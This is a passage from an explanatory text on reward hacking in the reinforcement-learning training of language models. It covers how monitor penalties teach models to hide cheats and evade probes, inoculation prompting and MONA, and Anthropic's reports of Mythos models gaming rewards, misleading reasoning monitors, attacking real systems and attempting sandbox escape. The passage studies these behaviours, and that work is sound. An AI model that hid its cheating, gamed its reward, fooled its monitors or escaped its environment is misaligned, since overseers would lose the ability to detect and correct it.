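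Subtracting a penalty from its reward is the obvious choice, but it can teach concealment. Suppose that six of eight attempts at a task are honest and fail, and that two pass by the same shortcut. The monitor flags only one of the two, perhaps because the other includes a reassuring comment. GRPO would then assign these advantages:

| Response to the flagged attempt | Flagged shortcut | Unflagged shortcut | Each honest failure |
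|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Subtract 1 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Subtract 2 | −2.00 | +2.00 | 0 |
| Discard it | none | +2.45 | −0.41 |
| Replace it with an honest success | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Training makes any feature that distinguishes the unflagged shortcut from the flagged one, such as the comment, more probable. The two shortcuts' advantages differ by 4.00 with the larger penalty, 3.02 with the smaller one and 2.45 if the developer discards the flagged attempt. The developer could instead replace the flagged attempt with an honest solution, which would also have an advantage of +1.73, but only if one is available. The unflagged shortcut still earns a large reward in every row.

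Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared penalizing flagged solutions with discarding them. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems, which it could pass by writing its own version of the function that runs the tests. They ran each experiment ten times. Without a monitor, all ten runs ended in reward hacking, meaning that cheats outnumbered correct solutions. With a simple penalty from either kind of monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

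The model learned to conceal its cheating. With a language model as judge, 29% of cheats had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without a monitor. The share with printed, labeled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains the judge's failure. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34%.

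When the model was trained against a probe, it first found cheats that the probe already missed. Later its internal activity changed, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have before training. Discarding flagged attempts completely prevented this change, but the model still found cheats that the probe missed, as one would expect from the table. Discarding did not help when the monitor was a language model.

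Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also taught the model to evade probes more. In the harshest version, the penalty rose with the probe's score and counted double. In 40% of those runs, the model learned to keep the probe's score low by giving almost only wrong answers.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors whose mistakes were random and so left no pattern for the model to exploit. These monitors did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

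Even a monitor that the model can't fool has to be accurate enough to make honesty pay. Suppose it judges each attempt correctly with probability $a$, the penalty equals the reward for passing, cheats always pass and honest attempts pass with probability $p$. Cheating then earns $1-a$ on average and honest work earns $p-(1-a)$, so honest work earns more only if

$$a > 1 - \frac{p}{2}.$$

The monitor has to be right more than 90% of the time if the model can solve 20% of the problems honestly, but about 76% is enough if it can solve 49%. Easier problems also helped when there was no monitor. When the model could initially solve 49% of the problems, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking, and cheating took hold about 70 training steps later.

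Wong and colleagues then combined the changes that had worked: more sensitive monitors, easier problems, a stronger judge, and, for probes, discarding flagged responses instead of penalizing them. They tested the combination on two other tasks. In medical chat, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess, cheating fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level seen after training without the loophole, and performance fell by at most about a point. In short biographies, where the model could earn reward by inventing facts, the judge reduced cheating by 86 points but the probe by only 9. Even with the judge, only 32% of the claims were correct, compared with 49% after training without the loophole.

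These results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers. A larger model could learn to hide its behavior in ways that are harder to detect, though stronger judges lost less accuracy during training.

Developers can avoid much of the pressure on a model to hide its cheating by keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward. Anthropic says in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it doesn't train directly against its training monitors and uses what they flag to find and repair faulty environments. In its tests, the monitors caught about 90% of the kinds of cheat often enough to rate them as severe problems. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview, the model the document covers, try to disguise those kinds of cheat. The model got none of them below that threshold in one attempt, but about 40% with up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning.

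Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. In one of the security incidents in Anthropic's September assessment, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated while it attacked real systems. A monitor that read this reasoning flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When the company removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the rest of the record, it flagged about 50%.

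### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what else a model learns when some of its cheating earns reward. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, such as an instruction to hard-code a solution that passes the tests, and leaves it out when the model is in use (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). In four experiments with fine-tuning on bad examples, models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and lost little of the useful skill.

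The gradient formula partly explains why this can work. Each update depends on the history $h_t$, which includes the instruction, so the model learns to cheat after someone has allowed it. This need not make it cheat at other times. The instruction also changes what the cheat seems to mean, because a model that hard-codes an answer on request is being obedient.

The strongest evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues' November 2025 study at Anthropic. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in that study by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic began using it to train Claude. Safety training after the cheating was less reliable, removing the misconduct from chat-like tests but leaving up to 70% of it in some tests of agents.

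Khalifa and Khan found an equally sharp divide in their number puzzles, where models cheated in nearly every training attempt with an inoculation prompt and almost never without one. This also suggests a drawback of the prompt, because a model that cheats in nearly every attempt gets little practice at the task itself.

The main weakness of inoculation prompting is that other prompts can bring the misconduct back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The misconduct returned under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, a prompt that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt also brought the misconduct back. A request such as "just get the tests to pass" resembles some inoculation prompts,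 so ordinary requests might trigger the misconduct too.

Conditions closer to reinforcement learning reduced the problem. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When its examples came from another model, it gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt. When it learned from its own answers, as it would in reinforcement learning, the rate was 11.6%, and related prompts had no effect. In a similar experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the examples included written reasoning. The reasoning can explain only part of that drop, since the rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed it from the same examples. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning itself, so they don't show how much misconduct the prompts would bring back in Claude.

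Later work has started to explain which prompts bring the unwanted behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts do this more when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) invented a new word for the inoculation prompt, so that no user would type it, but prompts without the word still led to misconduct. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as an accidental trigger and tests a further round of training that teaches the model to give its normal answers even when that prompt returns.

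Inoculation can also interfere with monitoring. One of the cheats that Anthropic's training monitors missed was described as permissible in an inoculation prompt, so the monitor treated it as permissible.

### Judging a step before its result is known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, changed how the agent gets credit for its actions. Their method is called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Under an outcome reward, an early step that sets up a cheat gets reinforced when the cheat pays off. MONA trains each action only on

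$$r_t + A(h_t, a_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $A$ is the approval of an overseer, who may be a person or a model. The overseer asks whether the action looks like a good way to proceed, which includes thinking about its likely consequences. What actually happens afterwards doesn't affect the action's score.

In the first of three experiments with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, because the reward for passing them also reinforced how it had written them. Under MONA, the model was rewarded for its tests only according to how good they looked to the overseer, and it didn't learn to weaken them.

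In the second experiment, a model reviewed loan applications in two steps, and the overseer didn't want it to use a sensitive detail about the applicant. Ordinary training taught the model to pass the detail to its second step in a disguised form. MONA removed the incentive because it didn't reward the first step for making the second more successful. The third experiment was a grid puzzle in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, monitored by a camera. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes for extra reward, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

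The method could train the trip agent to ask for consent before buying. In the earlier PPO example, the critic gave buying at once positive credit and asking first negative credit. An overseer could instead give asking 0.9 and buying a non-refundable fare without asking 0.2, on the grounds that the purchase is reckless. A later rise in the fare wouldn't lower the score for asking. But if the developer trained the overseer to predict the final score, it would work like PPO's critic and score the purchase higher.

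An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good in advance. The AppWorld agent learned from its final scores that reading the documentation helps. A MONA agent would learn this only if the overseer already valued it. In the grid puzzle, the designers wanted the lower reward, but in other tasks the agent could miss an excellent plan. MONA also targets cheats that take several steps, so it would not stop the cheat in Wong and colleagues' programming problems, where the model rewrote the test function in a single response, unless the overseer noticed it.

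### Anthropic's account of its own training

Anthropic has described applying several of these remedies, but only its staff can see most of the evidence. According to its own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that didn't mention one. It was also piling on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

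By spring, the company was building training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing them for about a month, rebuilt its checks and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings. The process still missed some, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

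Anthropic also built environments that reward restraint. In one type, it adds a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, then rewards the agent only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This rewards the kind of honest report for which the trip agent scored 0 in attempt C. Some of the environments for Mythos Preview gave no reward for finishing the task, so breaking a rule more discreetly could not increase the model's reward.

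Anthropic left early versions of the impossible tasks out of Mythos 5 after training one version of the model with them and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, but it also had a penalty for unnecessary questions. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

Its September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises that they had been told were offline. In the most serious, Mythos 5 published malicious software that real computers installed. Anthropic then tested eight models in simulations. The first column of figures shows how often they did something severely harmful in a security exercise, and the second how often they tried to break out of their restricted environment during other technical work:

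| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on both measures. But they did no better than several older models on severely harmful actions, so much of the improvement there reflects how unusually bad Mythos 5 was. The decline in attempted escapes is more consistent.

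Anthropic also measured biased reasoning, such as explaining away signs that a target is real. A model graded each attempt from 1 (best) to 10. Anthropic continued training the same half-trained version of Mythos 5 in two ways. Training with more of the restraint environments lowered the average grade from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the training that produced the released Mythos 5 lowered it only to 4.1. This comparison is better evidence than one between different models, because the two versions shared most of their training history. The penalty for questions could still account for part of the difference.

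The company found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes and didn't become more common over time, so the rewards don't seem to have directly caused it. In the simulated security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, which makes it hard to predict what they would do on a real network.
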